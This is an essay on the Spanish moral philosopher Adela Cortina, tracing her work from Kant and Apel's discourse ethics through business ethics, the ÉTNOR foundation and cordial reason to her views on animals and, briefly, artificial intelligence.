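# Adela Cortina: a moral philosopher's path from discourse ethics to the ethics of artificial intelligence

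## From Valencia to Munich and Frankfurt: how Cortina came to discourse ethics, 1947–1987

Adela Cortina, born in Valencia in 1947, is a Spanish moral philosopher and emeritus professor of ethics and political philosophy at the University of Valencia. She has written a book on artificial intelligence, *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (2025), and still lectures on the subject. Nova Ciencia's *Conferencia de Adela Cortina sobre la IA en la UPCT* (2026) reports that she told an audience in Cartagena on 29 October 2026 that "so-called" AI cannot answer humanity's great questions. The ideas she argues from go back to the 1970s and 1980s, when she was looking for a morality that Spaniards of different beliefs could share after the Franco dictatorship.

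### Kant in Valencia, Apel in Munich

Cortina took her philosophy degree at Valencia in 1969 and joined the metaphysics department there. Her first articles were about freedom in Sophocles and Heraclitus, but by 1974 she had turned to Immanuel Kant. Her doctoral thesis, on God in Kant's transcendental philosophy, won the faculty's doctoral prize. In it she traced three notions of God that Kant developed between his early writings and the unfinished *Opus Postumum*, and assessed the theology based on each. The Real Academia de Ciencias Morales y Políticas' *Curriculum vitae de Adela Cortina Orts* dates the doctorate to 1976. Some biographies, including UMNG's *Adela Cortina Orns* (2024), date it to 1979, but that must be too late, because in a 1978 article Cortina already describes the thesis as presented.

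Although very little of this looks like preparation for public ethics, it trained her in Kant's transcendental method, which starts from a fact nobody can sensibly deny and works back to the conditions that make it intelligible. She soon encountered the method again, applied to a different fact.

On 15 June 1977, the day of Spain's first democratic elections after Franco, Cortina flew to Germany, having already voted by post. The DAAD, the German academic exchange service, had given her a grant for a summer of language courses followed by two semesters at Munich. In *El legado filosófico de Karl-Otto Apel*, an address to Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences in February 2018, she says she hoped to find an ethics there that could give rational support to the civic morality Spaniards were already working out in daily life. She thought philosophy could not create that morality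 but could supply reasons for it, and so avoid both fundamentalism and relativism. In a longer version of the address, she adds that the matter was pressing because some people were saying that Spaniards could no longer share any morality, because National Catholicism, the regime's fusion of church and state, had supplied their common code and that code would disappear with the regime.

Cortina remembers finding no help at Valencia, where none of the three main camps defended practical reason, the idea that people can use reasons to settle how they ought to act. The positivists considered only knowledge of bare facts rational, the Marxists dismissed ethics as petty-bourgeois, and the scholastics taught from manuals with, in her phrase, no blood in their veins. The camps fought one another constantly.

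Cortina wrote this account from memory forty years later, in honour of a teacher, and prefaced it with Gabriel García Márquez's remark that a life is what one remembers, and how one remembers it in order to tell it. Valencia's scholastics would presumably have described themselves more favourably. Her CV supports the general direction of the story but suggests that her thinking changed more slowly. Its first item on Apel is a talk from October 1981, and in the intervening years she published mainly on Kant, religious faith and the method of ethics.

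In Germany she found much the same quarrel, but more proposed solutions. Marxists were beginning to admit that they had been wrong to reject ethics. The critical rationalists Karl Popper and Hans Albert took piecemeal reform as their model of reasonable conduct, but denied that anyone could finally justify a norm. In Cortina's view, this leaves people simply to decide. Another approach came from Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, who had known each other since Habermas was a student at Bonn. Cortina says she found what she was looking for in Apel's *Transformation der Philosophie* (1973).

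In March 1980 Cortina obtained lectureships in the history of philosophy and in ethics and sociology. In 1985 a Madrid publisher released Apel's *Transformation* in Spanish, in two volumes. She directed the translation and worked on it with Joaquín Chamorro and her husband, the philosopher Jesús Conill. In October 1986 she began a year in Frankfurt under Apel's supervision, on a grant from the Humboldt Foundation. In July 1987, before her year in Frankfurt ended, she became professor of ethics and political philosophy at Valencia.

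### From "I think" to "we argue"

Apel, born in Düsseldorf in 1922, came to ethics by asking why so many Germans had done their duty to the last day of the war, when it was lost and the cause was plainly immoral. Part of his answer, as Cortina reports it, was that Kant's universal concept of duty had shrunk in Germany to the professional code of officers and officials. He also explained their sense of duty using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, on which most adults never get beyond loyalty to law and order. The other part of his answer was contempt for argument. In *El vigor de la razón dialógica*, her obituary of Apel, Cortina (2019) recalls him describing how people said that nobody needed to give reasons because Hitler was in touch with the nation's "healthy feeling". Apel wanted a philosophy that would let people demand reasons and give them.

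Apel and Habermas first had to answer the positivists, who held that only science is rational. They did so with a theory of knowledge interests, which Habermas published in a 1965 article and Apel developed in another in 1968. According to the theory, people pursue knowledge with three standing aims. They want technical control of the world, which the natural sciences serve. They want to understand one another, so they interpret texts, traditions and each other's conduct. And they want emancipation, or freedom from power falsely presented as natural or necessary, which they pursue by criticising ideologies. If the theory is right, positivists have mistaken one human purpose for the whole of reason. But it does not follow that moral claims can be valid, and Apel needed a second step to show that they can.

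Kant had looked for the conditions of valid knowledge in the unity of a single mind, the "I think" that can accompany all its thoughts. Apel objected that nobody thinks alone. A thinker uses a language she learned from other people, and when she considers a thought valid, she holds that it would stand up to their objections. He used the term "methodical solipsism" for the assumption that one mind could in principle think and judge validity by itself. Apel kept Kant's method but started from the fact that people argue rather than from consciousness, replacing "I think" with "we argue". He called the result transcendental pragmatics, after pragmatics, the study of signs in relation to the people who use them.

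In *Filosofía del diálogo en los umbrales del tercer milenio*, an essay of the late 1990s, Cortina explains what people presuppose simply by arguing. A speaker who wants to reach an understanding implicitly claims that her words are intelligible, that she means them, that what she asserts is true, and that the norm she relies on is right. A hearer may challenge any of these claims. The speaker can answer a challenge to the first by explaining herself better and to the second by saying what she really thinks, but she can defend the last two only with arguments. Apel and Habermas reserve the word "discourse" for the exchange that follows.

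Some statements contradict what a person has to assume in order to make them. Cortina's example is telling somebody, in conversation, "you do not exist". Apel called this a performative self-contradiction and used it to test whether a claim is foundational. A claim passes if nobody can deny it without contradicting himself in this way and nobody can prove it without already assuming it. Albert had argued that every attempt at a final justification runs into an infinite regress, a circle or an arbitrary stop. Apel replied that the presuppositions of argument do not need to be derived from anything further, because Albert relies on them when he argues against them.

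Apel found two norms among these presuppositions. Everyone who could take part must grant everyone else the same right to argue for their interests, and all share responsibility for finding and solving the problems that discussion can solve. Habermas thought philosophy could reconstruct the rules that competent speakers follow, but could offer only weak foundations, whereas Apel wanted ultimate ones. Cortina sided with Apel, although most Spanish philosophers had until then preferred Habermas.

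Apel and Habermas also needed the distinction between strategic and communicative reason. People reason strategically when they treat one another as means or obstacles to their own ends. Game theory is the purest account of this kind of reasoning. People reason communicatively when they try to reach an understanding so that each can go on with his plans. Both men hold that communicative reasoning is basic and that strategic reasoning is parasitic on it. A liar can deceive his hearers only if they expect the truth. Apel argued that if all social reasoning were strategic, Kant's principle that we must treat persons as ends would be a dogma left over from the Christian belief that man is the image of God.

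This gives discourse ethics its defining test: a norm is just only if everyone affected would consent to it after a dialogue in symmetrical conditions, moved only by the better argument. That argument must show that the norm satisfies interests they can all share. The test turns Kant's categorical imperative into a conversation, since I no longer ask by myself whether I could will my rule as a universal law. It also changes the concept of a person to that of a valid interlocutor, someone able to take part in justifying the norms that affect her and therefore entitled to a hearing. Cortina later returned to this notion when she wrote about machines. On this view, respecting people requires taking their interests into account and letting them speak for those interests themselves. She points out that many potential interlocutors, above all the poor, have never had a real part in the discussions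 where others decide for them.

### An illustration: sharing water in a drought

An invented case shows the difference. A valley has one reservoir and a dry summer. Upstream, a few orchard owners control the sluice. Downstream are a town and some vegetable plots that landless labourers rent by the season. In the first round, the owners threaten to shut the sluice and the town threatens to cut the power to their pumps. They settle on 70 per cent of the water for the orchards and 30 for the town, a deal that will last until somebody finds a stronger threat. Both sides have reasoned well in the strategic sense, since each considered what the other could do to it. The labourers had nothing to threaten anyone with, so they were left out of the negotiation and got no water for their plots.

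In the second round everyone affected meets, labourers included, and threats do not count. A hydrologist says that the reservoir will be empty by September; someone doubts it, and she shows her measurements. An owner explains that a dead tree takes ten years to replace and a bed of lettuces one season, which the others can check and accept. Then he adds that the orchards have always had first call on the water. A labourer asks why that should count as a reason for people who never had any. He can think of no answer she could accept, and gives up the point. They agree on drinking water first, for every household alike, then enough to keep the trees alive, then the plots, with compensation for lost harvests and a new meeting each month. (The three knowledge interests all come into it: the forecast, the effort to see what trees and plots mean to those who live off them, and the discovery of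 a privilege under the name of custom.)

The orchards might even end up with about 70 per cent again. The same figure can be unjust after the first round and just after the second, because the test concerns the reasons for a rule and who could accept them. A unanimous vote does not prove that the rule is right either, because a labourer may have kept quiet for fear of an employer, and next year's tenants took no part.

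Apel did not expect the town to keep reasoning politely if the owners refused to come and kept the sluice closed. He called his theory an ethics of responsibility. Where a naive use of the norms would do more harm than good, he allowed and even required strategic means, provided that people also work to change the institutions that make argument impossible. Cortina would later add prudence, which she regards as a virtue of institutions as well as of individuals. Her applied ethics would grow out of this half of Apel's theory.

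### The ideal community and its critics

The example of the absent tenants leads to the most disputed part of the theory. If no actual meeting is ever complete or quite free of pressure, Apel holds that what is right would be settled by the agreement of an ideal community of communication, which leaves nobody out and in which only arguments count. Cortina calls the debates about this ideal community innumerable and singles out two critics, Javier Muguerza and Albrecht Wellmer.

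Muguerza, a Spanish philosopher who was on good terms with Cortina and wrote the prologue to her 1985 book on the Frankfurt School, called Apel's community a secular "communion of saints". He also named an essay on it after Baron Münchhausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. His serious objection was that people have often won their rights by refusing what everyone around them agreed on, so a theory that makes agreement the measure of justice seems to put the dissenter in the wrong.

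Wellmer, a German philosopher close to Habermas, argued in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986) that Apel's ideal of perfect communication undermines itself. People need to communicate because they are finite, differ from one another and misunderstand one another, so a community without these limits, differences and misunderstandings would have nothing more to say. He also argued that the rules of argument forbid people to suppress objections while arguing, but do not specify whom they must argue with or how they must act once the discussion is over.

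In Cortina's wording, Apel replies that the ideal community is a regulative idea in Kant's sense, which gives action a direction and allows people to criticise present conditions. She denies that it is an unrealisable utopia and says people ought to work at embodying it in a cosmopolitan society that is ready to argue in public about truth and justice. Unlike Kant's own regulative ideas, it is already presupposed by speakers whenever they argue, however far their actual circumstances fall short.

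This works rather well against Muguerza. If only an ideal agreement could settle a question, then no actual agreement is final, and the dissenter can always reopen the question. Cortina herself concludes that real agreements are fallible and never a criterion of what is right, and that we have only a criterion for judging procedures. She also grants Muguerza that dialogue needs dissent and protest to get started. Elsewhere she gives "I defend dissent as the goal of discourse" as an example of self-contradiction, but that applies only to someone who wants disagreement for its own sake, and Muguerza's dissenter usually wants to correct a wrong.

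Wellmer's objection is harder to answer. People can use a standard they will never reach only if they can say what getting nearer to it means, and it is doubtful that they can if the end point makes no sense. The best defence is probably to treat the ideal piecemeal, so that getting nearer means shutting out fewer people and making fewer threats. Anyone can see that the valley's second meeting was better than its first without picturing a perfect one, and Cortina's own phrase, dialogue in conditions as close as possible to symmetry, requires no more than that. Wellmer's doubt about what happens outside the discussion remains, since a person may understand what arguing commits her to and still not care about it afterwards.

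### A minimum for Spain after Franco

Cortina had her own doubts about discourse ethics and put them to Apel in writing. His answers form the epilogue to her *Razón comunicativa y responsabilidad solidaria* ("Communicative reason and shared responsibility", 1985), titled "¿Límites de la ética discursiva?" ("Limits of discourse ethics?"). The project she took to Frankfurt a year later, on whether an anthropology of values could overcome the limits of an ethics of principles, reflected these doubts. José Luis López Aranguren, the senior moral philosopher who wrote the prologue to her next book, listed what she found missing from the ethics of the day: happiness and the good life, the virtues, prudence, and moral feeling. She later developed her "cordial" version of discourse ethics from these themes.

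Cortina's next book, *Ética mínima* (1986), deliberately left most of it aside and set out to sketch a morality for what she calls the secular city. The preface to its later editions states that a norm is just only if the people affected have wanted it after a dialogue in conditions of symmetry. This ethics is minimal because it fixes only what citizens can require of one another as a matter of justice and leaves open what makes a life good or happy, on which they will continue to differ. It still requires respect for each person's autonomy and solidarity with the society in which people become persons. Aranguren read it as a protest against the thin "civil morality" then in fashion, which settled for whatever agreement was available. Cortina borrows Nietzsche's figures of the camel, who says "I must", the lion, who says "I want", and the child, and adds a chameleon, who says "I adapt", to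 represent what she feared Spaniards might become.

These ideas suited Spain. Under Franco the state had professed one religion and enforced one morality. A section heading in *Ética mínima* announces a requiem for "moral monism", and the next describes an interregnum. A civic ethics, a minimum of justice that citizens with different ideas of the good life can all accept, required neither Catholics nor atheists to give up their beliefs, and the last part of the book argues for an ethics open to religion. In *La hora de la sociedad civil*, Cortina (2006) praises Spain's politicians for their readiness to make pacts during the move to democracy, and writes of an "ethical transition" alongside the political one. But a pact can be merely a truce between parties who fear each other, and in the chapter of *Ética mínima* titled "Concord or strategy?" Cortina chooses concord.

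The theologian Marciano Vidal also defined civil ethics as the common moral minimum of a plural, democratic society, in a passage that *Virtudes públicas y ética civil* (1991) quotes at length. *La ética civil como factor de cohesión en la sociedad pluralista* raises three objections to the idea: that an ethics cannot be measured by the number of its precepts, that a consensus reached by voting easily becomes a dictatorship of the majority, and that it is false to contrast a single rational ethics with a plurality of religious beliefs. The first two largely do not apply to Cortina. Her minimum is a condition that norms must meet, not a short list of norms, and on her account a vote cannot make a norm just. The third is stronger. Her minimum rests on a Kantian picture of human beings as autonomous and made for dialogue, and in her preface she names the rivals who reject it or think it too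 narrow, among them Aristotelians, utilitarians, Nietzscheans and followers of Hegel. A citizen who takes his morality from revelation or from the customs of his community may well accept the procedure, but for his own reasons, which need not be Apel's.

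## Applied ethics, business ethics and the ÉTNOR Foundation, 1990–2006

When Cortina took up her chair in 1987, she had a test for norms, but a hospital or a company needs more than a test to decide what to do. A hospital committee deciding whether to stop a treatment cannot bring together everyone affected in symmetrical conditions, and it must also consider laws, professional habits and the patient. Habermas thought ethics should only justify morality. Cortina disagreed, and explained why in *Ética aplicada y democracia radical* ("Applied ethics and radical democracy", 1993) and, more briefly, in *El estatuto de la ética aplicada* (1996), an article for the journal *Isegoría*.

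In the article she suggests that applied ethics had become fashionable because people were noticing that they are valid interlocutors in whatever affects them, and wanted hospitals, companies and the media to treat them accordingly. The institutions themselves had to change, because well-meaning people can still produce bad results for everyone.

### Principles, cases and Apel's two levels

Cortina rejects the idea, suggested by the phrase "applied ethics", that philosophers hold a stock of principles and need only deduce what follows from them in each case. She argues that any universal principle is formal or procedural, so nobody can deduce much from it, while a principle with more content is no longer universal. Her example of the latter is John Rawls's principles of justice, which Rawls himself offered only to Western liberal democracies. She also thinks the deductive model reverses the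 order in which applied ethics developed, since the demand for it came from medicine, business and ecology, where people discover values in the course of their work.

The opposite method starts from cases. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin had defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), and they had some evidence that it worked. Specialists in bioethics who could never agree on ultimate principles had agreed on maxims for treating patients and research subjects. Cortina grants that this works well in practice, but maxims can conflict. If a patient refuses a transfusion that would save her life, her doctors cannot both respect her decision and protect her health, and a list of maxims alone gives them no rational way to choose. Cortina also argues that the maxims themselves depend on the principle of discourse ethics.

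Cortina is closer to Apel, who divided ethics into part A, which justifies the principle, and part B, which governs its use where others may not act fairly and therefore allows strategic action. She agrees that demanding ideal conduct everywhere would be irresponsible, but she thinks part B offers too little guidance. Strategy matters a great deal in business and politics but much less in medicine, and even in business, permission to use it does not settle which values a company should pursue. The two-part scheme also still suggests that the principle is complete before anyone applies it.

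### Starting from the good of an activity

Cortina calls her method critical hermeneutics. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and like interpretation, the method is circular. One understands the principle by seeing what it requires in fields such as medicine or business, and then uses it to judge those fields. She compares the principle to a melody that each field plays in its own version. To learn what it requires in each field, philosophers have to work with doctors, nurses, managers and journalists.

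Cortina starts from Aristotle, by way of Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. MacIntyre describes a practice as a cooperative activity that aims at goods internal to it, and the virtues as the habits people need to reach those goods. Cortina extends this account to social activities in general. Health care exists for the good of the patient, politics for the common good of citizens, and teaching to pass on culture and form people who can think critically. The aim of each activity is already given, so someone who enters it deliberates only about the means.

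The article ends with six steps for designing the ethics of an activity. The company is her most developed example, and it fits them as follows:

1. Determine the good that gives the activity its meaning and its social legitimacy. For a company, this is to satisfy human needs with quality.
2. Find the means suited to producing that good in a modern society. For a company they include the market, competition and the pursuit of profit, none of which she considers immoral in itself.
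3. Ask which virtues and values people must adopt to reach the good. Cortina mentions quality, fairness, shared responsibility and skill in using resources, above all human ones.
4. Identify the values of the society's civic ethics and the rights it grants to people. A company may not override the rights of employees, consumers or suppliers on the ground that it has to make a profit.
5. Ask what justice requires in this field according to the principle of discourse ethics, which allows people to question the norms in force. The company's rules are just only if everyone affected could accept them after a rational dialogue.
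6. Leave the decision to those affected, who weigh the consequences with the help of advisers and of criteria from several ethical traditions, utilitarianism included.

Suppose a food company could raise its profits by paying its growers two months late. Profit is a legitimate means, and the law may allow the delay. But the growers would be lending the company money without having agreed to, and the smallest might go bankrupt. If the managers could not defend the delay to the growers, it would fail at the fifth step, however much shareholders gained. If the company is short of cash, the two sides might accept a shorter delay with interest, and they would need figures and forecasts to agree on the terms.

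Cortina separates steps four and five, though they look alike, because vested interests can shape a society's shared morality until it condemns the people who do most for justice. She therefore wants a standard from which to criticise that morality. She likewise holds that an activity must respect the law to be legitimate, but that the law has gaps and cannot regulate everything.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is also the step most open to dispute in business. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, within the rules of the game. He would say that Cortina has swapped the end and the means. Her use of MacIntyre is also awkward, since *After Virtue* contrasts internal goods with money, power and status, and portrays the modern manager as someone who never questions the ends he serves. Cortina answers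 that society tolerates companies, and protects them by law, because of what they provide. She calls a company that treats profit as its end "demoralised". This is a good argument about why a society should permit companies, but it does not show that their founders share society's aim. The fifth step does not depend on the first, however, and a follower of Friedman would still have to explain to the growers why they should accept the rule.

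### Contracts, character and trust

Cortina wrote *Ética de la empresa* ("Business ethics", 1994) with Jesús Conill, Agustín Domingo and Domingo García-Marzá, who had been her first doctoral student. In an October 2004 lecture with the same title, she summarised what the group had argued since then. Business ethics prepares people to make prudent and just decisions, and a company has an ethical climate when people at every level know that decisions usually follow certain values. She follows José Ortega y Gasset in treating "demoralised", rather than "immoral", as the opposite of "moral". A demoralised person, like a door off its hinges, no longer works properly. On this view, a company needs ethics to function properly, so ethics is not an extra department to add when there is money for it.

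The claim that a company is answerable to everyone it affects rests on a distinction between three kinds of contract. The legal contract binds the company to what it has signed. The psychological contract covers what people hope to get from the company, but a company can satisfy hopes and still be unjust, because some hopes are illegitimate and the hopes of the best-placed people tend to come first. So the group adds a moral contract, which García-Marzá set out at length in 2004. It covers the legitimate expectations of everyone affected, including shareholders, workers, suppliers and customers. Only dialogue can establish which expectations are legitimate. The Cámara de Comercio de España's *Guía de responsabilidad social de la empresa* adopts García-Marzá's criterion that companies must answer only to morally legitimate interests.

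This is stricter than the corporate social responsibility that the European Commission was promoting at the time, which the Commission defined in its green paper as the voluntary integration of social and environmental concerns. The Commission treated business ethics as part of social responsibility. Cortina insisted that social responsibility was part of business ethics, because a company must meet an expectation that people can justify even if it would rather not.

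Cortina edited the collection *Construir confianza* ("Building trust", 2003). Its contributors included the economist Amartya Sen, who had spoken at a European business ethics congress that the group hosted in 2001. He argued that companies should help to build a decent society as well as create wealth. The sociologist Manuel Castells, another contributor, held that in volatile global markets a company needs to know who it is, where it stands and where it is going. Cortina connects this to trust by arguing that people come to rely on a company whose character they know, and that a company forms its character by repeatedly deciding in the same spirit. In her view, certificates and measurements can accompany this process but cannot replace it.

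She also thinks that trust benefits a company, since people who share values need less supervision and coordination. Kant wrote that even a people of devils would prefer peace to war, and she adds that they would also prefer a company run on shared values. But a devil who can win trust with a well-written code of ethics has no prudential reason to do more, so the rest of the case for business ethics has to come from justice.

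### How ÉTNOR began and how it works

In the early 1990s business ethics was growing in the United States, partly in response to scandals such as Watergate, and had reached some European countries but not Spain. In an interview for la diaria's *La ética cordial* (2015), Cortina gave this as the reason for creating ÉTNOR, the Foundation for the Ethics of Business and Organisations, and said its founders had not expected it to last long. It began in 1991 as a seminar in Valencia where academics and businesspeople discussed economic ethics. The seminar became a foundation in October 1994, which is why some accounts date ÉTNOR to 1991 while Cortina's CV dates it to 1994. By 2004 it had met more than a hundred times.

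Cortina helped to found the ÉTNOR Foundation and was its academic director from the start. The founders included both individuals and organisations. The current statutes give them permanent seats on the board, though the published version does not list their names (Fundación Étnor, 2024). The academic director must be a moral philosopher of recognised standing, sits on the board and its executive committee, and guides research and training, but may not take on management tasks. Board members are unpaid. The foundation's money comes from the founders' endowment, donors and paid services. Donors, who may be people or companies, form a council that can propose new board members.

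Besides the seminar, ÉTNOR runs courses, conducts research and advises organisations on ethical codes, conduct manuals and good governance. A profile on Motherbase lists codes for the steelmaker Aceralia, the pulp company ENCE and ONCE, Spain's organisation for blind people. In 2006 the foundation's observatory studied ethics and social responsibility in companies across the Valencian region. The Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *ERSE* records the observatory as an example of good practice. ÉTNOR also carried out an ethics audit of the supermarket chain Mercadona. Cortina believes it was the first anywhere, while Motherbase calls it the first in Spain.

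### Can a friend of companies criticise them?

Javier Rodríguez Marcos asked Cortina in a newspaper interview, republished on the website Almudí, whether she was afraid that companies would order an audit to show off. She replied that ÉTNOR gives no seals or prizes. She said many companies ask the foundation to write a code and do all the work itself, but it is not interested in that and prefers to meet managers, workers and others affected. She described social responsibility as a management tool, a measure of prudence and a demand of justice. Slides on the site of Ecuador's Universidad del Azuay contain the same formula and a warning that without solid business ethics, social responsibility is reduced to cosmetics or bureaucracy.

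The reply about method is stronger, because a code that employees and suppliers have argued over is harder to use as decoration than one bought ready-made. The reply about prizes is less convincing, since ÉTNOR's present statutes list recognising distinguished people and organisations among its activities. Praise from Cortina, the academic director, can also serve as a seal of approval. When Rodríguez Marcos asked whether people could shop at Mercadona with a clear conscience, she said she would say yes, then added that they should not make propaganda.

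The second part of the objection concerns ÉTNOR's distance from business. As ÉTNOR's president, Tortosa Cosme (2013) sent an invitation, *Empresas rentables en tiempos de crisis*, to a session with a Mercadona director in the cultural centre of Bancaja, a Valencian savings bank for which ÉTNOR had also worked. *Avanzando hacia una sociedad más sostenible* (AVE y Fundación Étnor) reports on a workshop the foundation ran with AVE, an association of Valencian business owners. The foundation's new manager was once general secretary of the region's employers' confederation, according to *Étnor Foundation Appoints New Manager to Promote Business Ethics* (Diari València). Cortina herself sat on the social council of Inditex, the owner of Zara, in 2004.

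She defends this closeness on principle. She argues that companies are human activities, so some are more moral than others, and that countries need them for wealth and jobs. Her method requires philosophers to think about an activity from inside, because someone who imagines the economy from a desk will get it wrong. But in *Problemas éticos actuales* (2010) she warns that hermeneutics always risks ceasing to be critical and becoming a "domesticated ethics", content with whatever exists.

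ÉTNOR's rules leave it open to conflicts of interest, because companies can pay for its services, donate to it and propose members of its board, and nothing in the statutes requires it to publish what it finds at a client. None of this proves that it went easy on anyone, but the most convincing evidence that it didn't would be an audit that embarrassed the company paying for it. After the financial crisis, Cortina said that she had collected some twenty terms from her field then in use in business, such as "ethical banking", and wondered how such a crisis could have happened all the same. Bancaja had by then become part of Bankia, which the Spanish state rescued in 2012. The case shows how little ÉTNOR's kind of work can guarantee, though the foundation can hardly be blamed, since its work for the bank was a report on which issues mattered to the people the bank affected.

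### Public committees and the Valencia School

By 2004 Cortina also belonged to Spain's national commission on assisted human reproduction and to an advisory committee on the ethics of scientific and technological research, and she later listed a seat on the health ministry's advisory council. She noticed that when such committees had to report on a disputed subject, they first looked up what other countries had concluded. She saw this habit as the beginning of a civic ethics that crosses borders.

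Meanwhile a group had formed around her. Conill worked on economic ethics and hermeneutics, García-Marzá on companies, and José Félix Lozano on professional and business codes. In 1999 Cortina began directing a doctoral programme in ethics and democracy that the University of Valencia ran with the Universitat Jaume I in nearby Castellón, and the two universities added a master's degree ten years later. The group set out its shared method in *Razón pública y éticas aplicadas* ("Public reason and applied ethics", 2003), which Cortina edited with García-Marzá.

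In 2010 Cortina wrote of "what we might call the Valencia School" and named critical hermeneutics as its method. In *Adela Cortina*, Sánchez Pachón (2015) treats the name as just coming into use and applies it to a group of moral philosophers in Valencia and Castellón who also organise congresses and foundations. He had written his doctoral thesis on her at another university, La Rioja, so the label is not only the group's own, though those who use it know the work well and admire it. The school's members share a recognisable approach, which is to start from what doctors, managers or officials already do and look there for the principle that Apel had found in the act of arguing.

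## Cordial reason, the Royal Academy and her books for a wide public, 2007–2018

After years of applying discourse ethics to companies, hospitals and public committees, Cortina returned to the theory. In *Ética de la razón cordial* ("The ethics of cordial reason", 2007), she asked why people seldom act on the moral principles they so readily declare. Sánchez Pachón quotes her as saying that an "abyss" separates the declarations from the actions.

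She approaches the problem through H. G. Wells's novel *The Island of Doctor Moreau*, in which a scientist remakes animals in human shape and drills them in a code of laws. The creatures learn the code but eventually kill Moreau and return to the wild. Cortina explains that they had laws but no bond. She points out that the word "obligation" comes from the Latin *ligatio*, a tie. In her view, people feel obliged to one another because they recognise that they are already tied to one another, and without that recognition they can recite a law but feel no obligation to follow it.

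She gave the theory its most compact form in *Lo justo como núcleo de las ciencias morales y políticas* (2008) ("The just as the core of the moral and political sciences"), her admission speech to the Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences. She delivered it on 2 December 2008, taking the seat of the metaphysician Antonio Millán-Puelles and becoming the first woman among the Academy's full members, 151 years after its foundation. Her CV dates the foundation to 1853, but this seems to be a slip. Julio Iglesias de Ussel, a member of the Academy, gave the date as 9 September 1857 in a talk reported by the Real Academia Nacional de Medicina de España, and her publisher, Planeta de Libros, also gives 1857.

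### What arguing does not supply

Cortina thinks Apel and Habermas gave too narrow an account of how people recognize each other as valid interlocutors, because they considered only the ability to make and defend claims. People may learn which norm is just through a procedure for testing norms, but the procedure cannot make them care. Cortina told the Academy that people have no reason to care whether a norm is just unless they can value justice, or whether it serves others unless they can value other people. Without this capacity to value, discourse ethics would be bloodless, which is almost exactly what she remembered thinking of the scholastic manuals in Valencia.

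She therefore argues that the ability to communicate presupposes several other abilities, including the ability to appreciate values. Apel and Habermas had concentrated on norms, which everyone might accept, and left values aside as subjective. Cortina follows Max Scheler and Ortega in holding that values are relational but not relative. They require somebody to appreciate them, but the appreciation does not create them. She finds Kant more realistic than his successors on this point, since his categorical imperative binds people only because persons have a worth of their own.

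Feeling also helps people recognise injustice, as well as motivating them to act. Cortina quotes the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who says that people without compassion cannot grasp the suffering of others and those incapable of indignation cannot perceive injustice. In the drought example, an orchard owner who felt nothing at the sight of the labourers' withered plots could follow every argument at the meeting and still not see what there was to discuss. The feeling Cortina has in mind is more than a passing mood. An interview recommended in ASINJA's *En el siglo XXI es inadmisible que no hayamos acabado con la* (2026) describes empathy as a fleeting understanding of another person, while compassion also involves acting to relieve their suffering.

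Judging fairly also requires a character disposed to put interests that everyone can share before one's own, and to accept a better argument even when one loses something by doing so. People don't acquire this disposition by reading the rules of discourse. Cortina compares it to a shoemaker's skill, which takes daily practice and good leather, where the leather includes educated feelings.

She calls all this "cordial reason", a phrase she takes from Ortega. The Latin *cor* means heart, but she told La Diaria that it also covers talent, courage and even the "stomach" that she thinks many things in life require. The idea completes the project she took to Frankfurt in 1986. Apel had suggested an anthropology of knowledge that would set out what people need to judge what is true, and Cortina wanted an anthropology of value that would do the same for what is just.

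She also draws on Amartya Sen, who judges societies by what they enable people to do and be. People can accept or reject a norm only if they have the relevant capabilities, most of which need protection and schooling. For Cortina, the point of human rights is to secure these capabilities. No real agreement, however large the majority, may sacrifice the basic capabilities of anyone who could take part in the dialogue, because the dialogue exists for the sake of such people. This gives her theory more content than Apel's. His principle requires the valley to invite the labourers, and hers also requires it to ensure that they can read the hydrologist's figures.

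### Whether a heart can be universal

In a review of the 2007 book, Molina Velásquez (2008) observes that following one's heart is a problem mainly because no two people's hearts are alike. This is a difficulty for a theory meant to hold for everyone.

Apel based that claim on performative self-contradiction, a test that Cortina's additions do not pass. Someone who argues about water rights without compassion does not contradict himself. Cortina usually says that dialogue would make no sense without the capacity to value and to feel, which is weaker than saying it would be impossible. Many people enter arguments to win them or because it is their job.

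The universal claim still holds if one separates what makes a norm just from what enables a person to see that it is just and to want it. Cortina agrees with Apel that a norm is just because everyone affected would agree to it. The norm then binds the man without compassion as much as anyone else, though he is bad at noticing it. But this makes cordial reason an account of moral competence and how to teach it, rather than a deeper foundation for morality. Cortina wants it to be both, and calls the mutual recognition of embodied, feeling persons a condition of the possibility of communication. Her account of moral competence seems much better supported than her claim to a deeper foundation.

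Cortina's criticism of John Rawls also raises a problem for cordial reason. Rawls used reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles and considered convictions until they fit together. Cortina objects that this starts from what a society, or the philosopher reading it, already believes. As evidence, she cites Peter Carruthers, Tom Regan and Martha Nussbaum, who applied the method to animals and reached three different conclusions. But families and schools also train feelings, and they have often taught children to pity some people and despise others. Her best answer is that the people despised can join the discussion and object. Rodríguez Medina's *Ética de la razón cordial como complemento y fundamento de una ética intercultural* presents cordial reason as a basis for an ethics shared across cultures, but cordial reason can probably serve as one only if arguments can still correct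 feelings.

### Persons and animals

Cortina told the Academy that her ethics is anthropocentric, and that defenders of animals were therefore challenging its core. The Great Ape Project, led by the philosophers Peter Singer and Paola Cavalieri, sought basic rights for great apes and had won support in Spain's parliament. Cortina answered the defenders of animals at length in *Las fronteras de la persona* (2009) ("The boundaries of the person"), where she calls Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) the Bible of the animal movement. According to Hall's *Reseñas bibliográficas. Adela Cortina, Las fronteras de la persona*, she argues that animals have inner value and that people have obligations towards them, but that animals lack dignity and so have no rights.

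Cortina's argument starts from the purpose of a moral community, whose members decide together on the norms they will live by, take on duties, claim rights and answer for what they do. A being belongs to the community if there is some point in justifying an action to it, because it could accept or reject the justification. Members must also be able to recognise dignity and vulnerability in themselves and others, and they need the community to develop their abilities. Cortina later applied much the same standard to machines.

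In the article *Las teorías de las justicia y la cuestión de los animales* she connects this to rights. She argues that a being can hold a right only if it can, at least potentially, understand what a right is and why it matters to a good life. People who are denied a right know that others are treating them unjustly, and their self-esteem suffers. On this account, dignity belongs to beings who can give and receive recognition.

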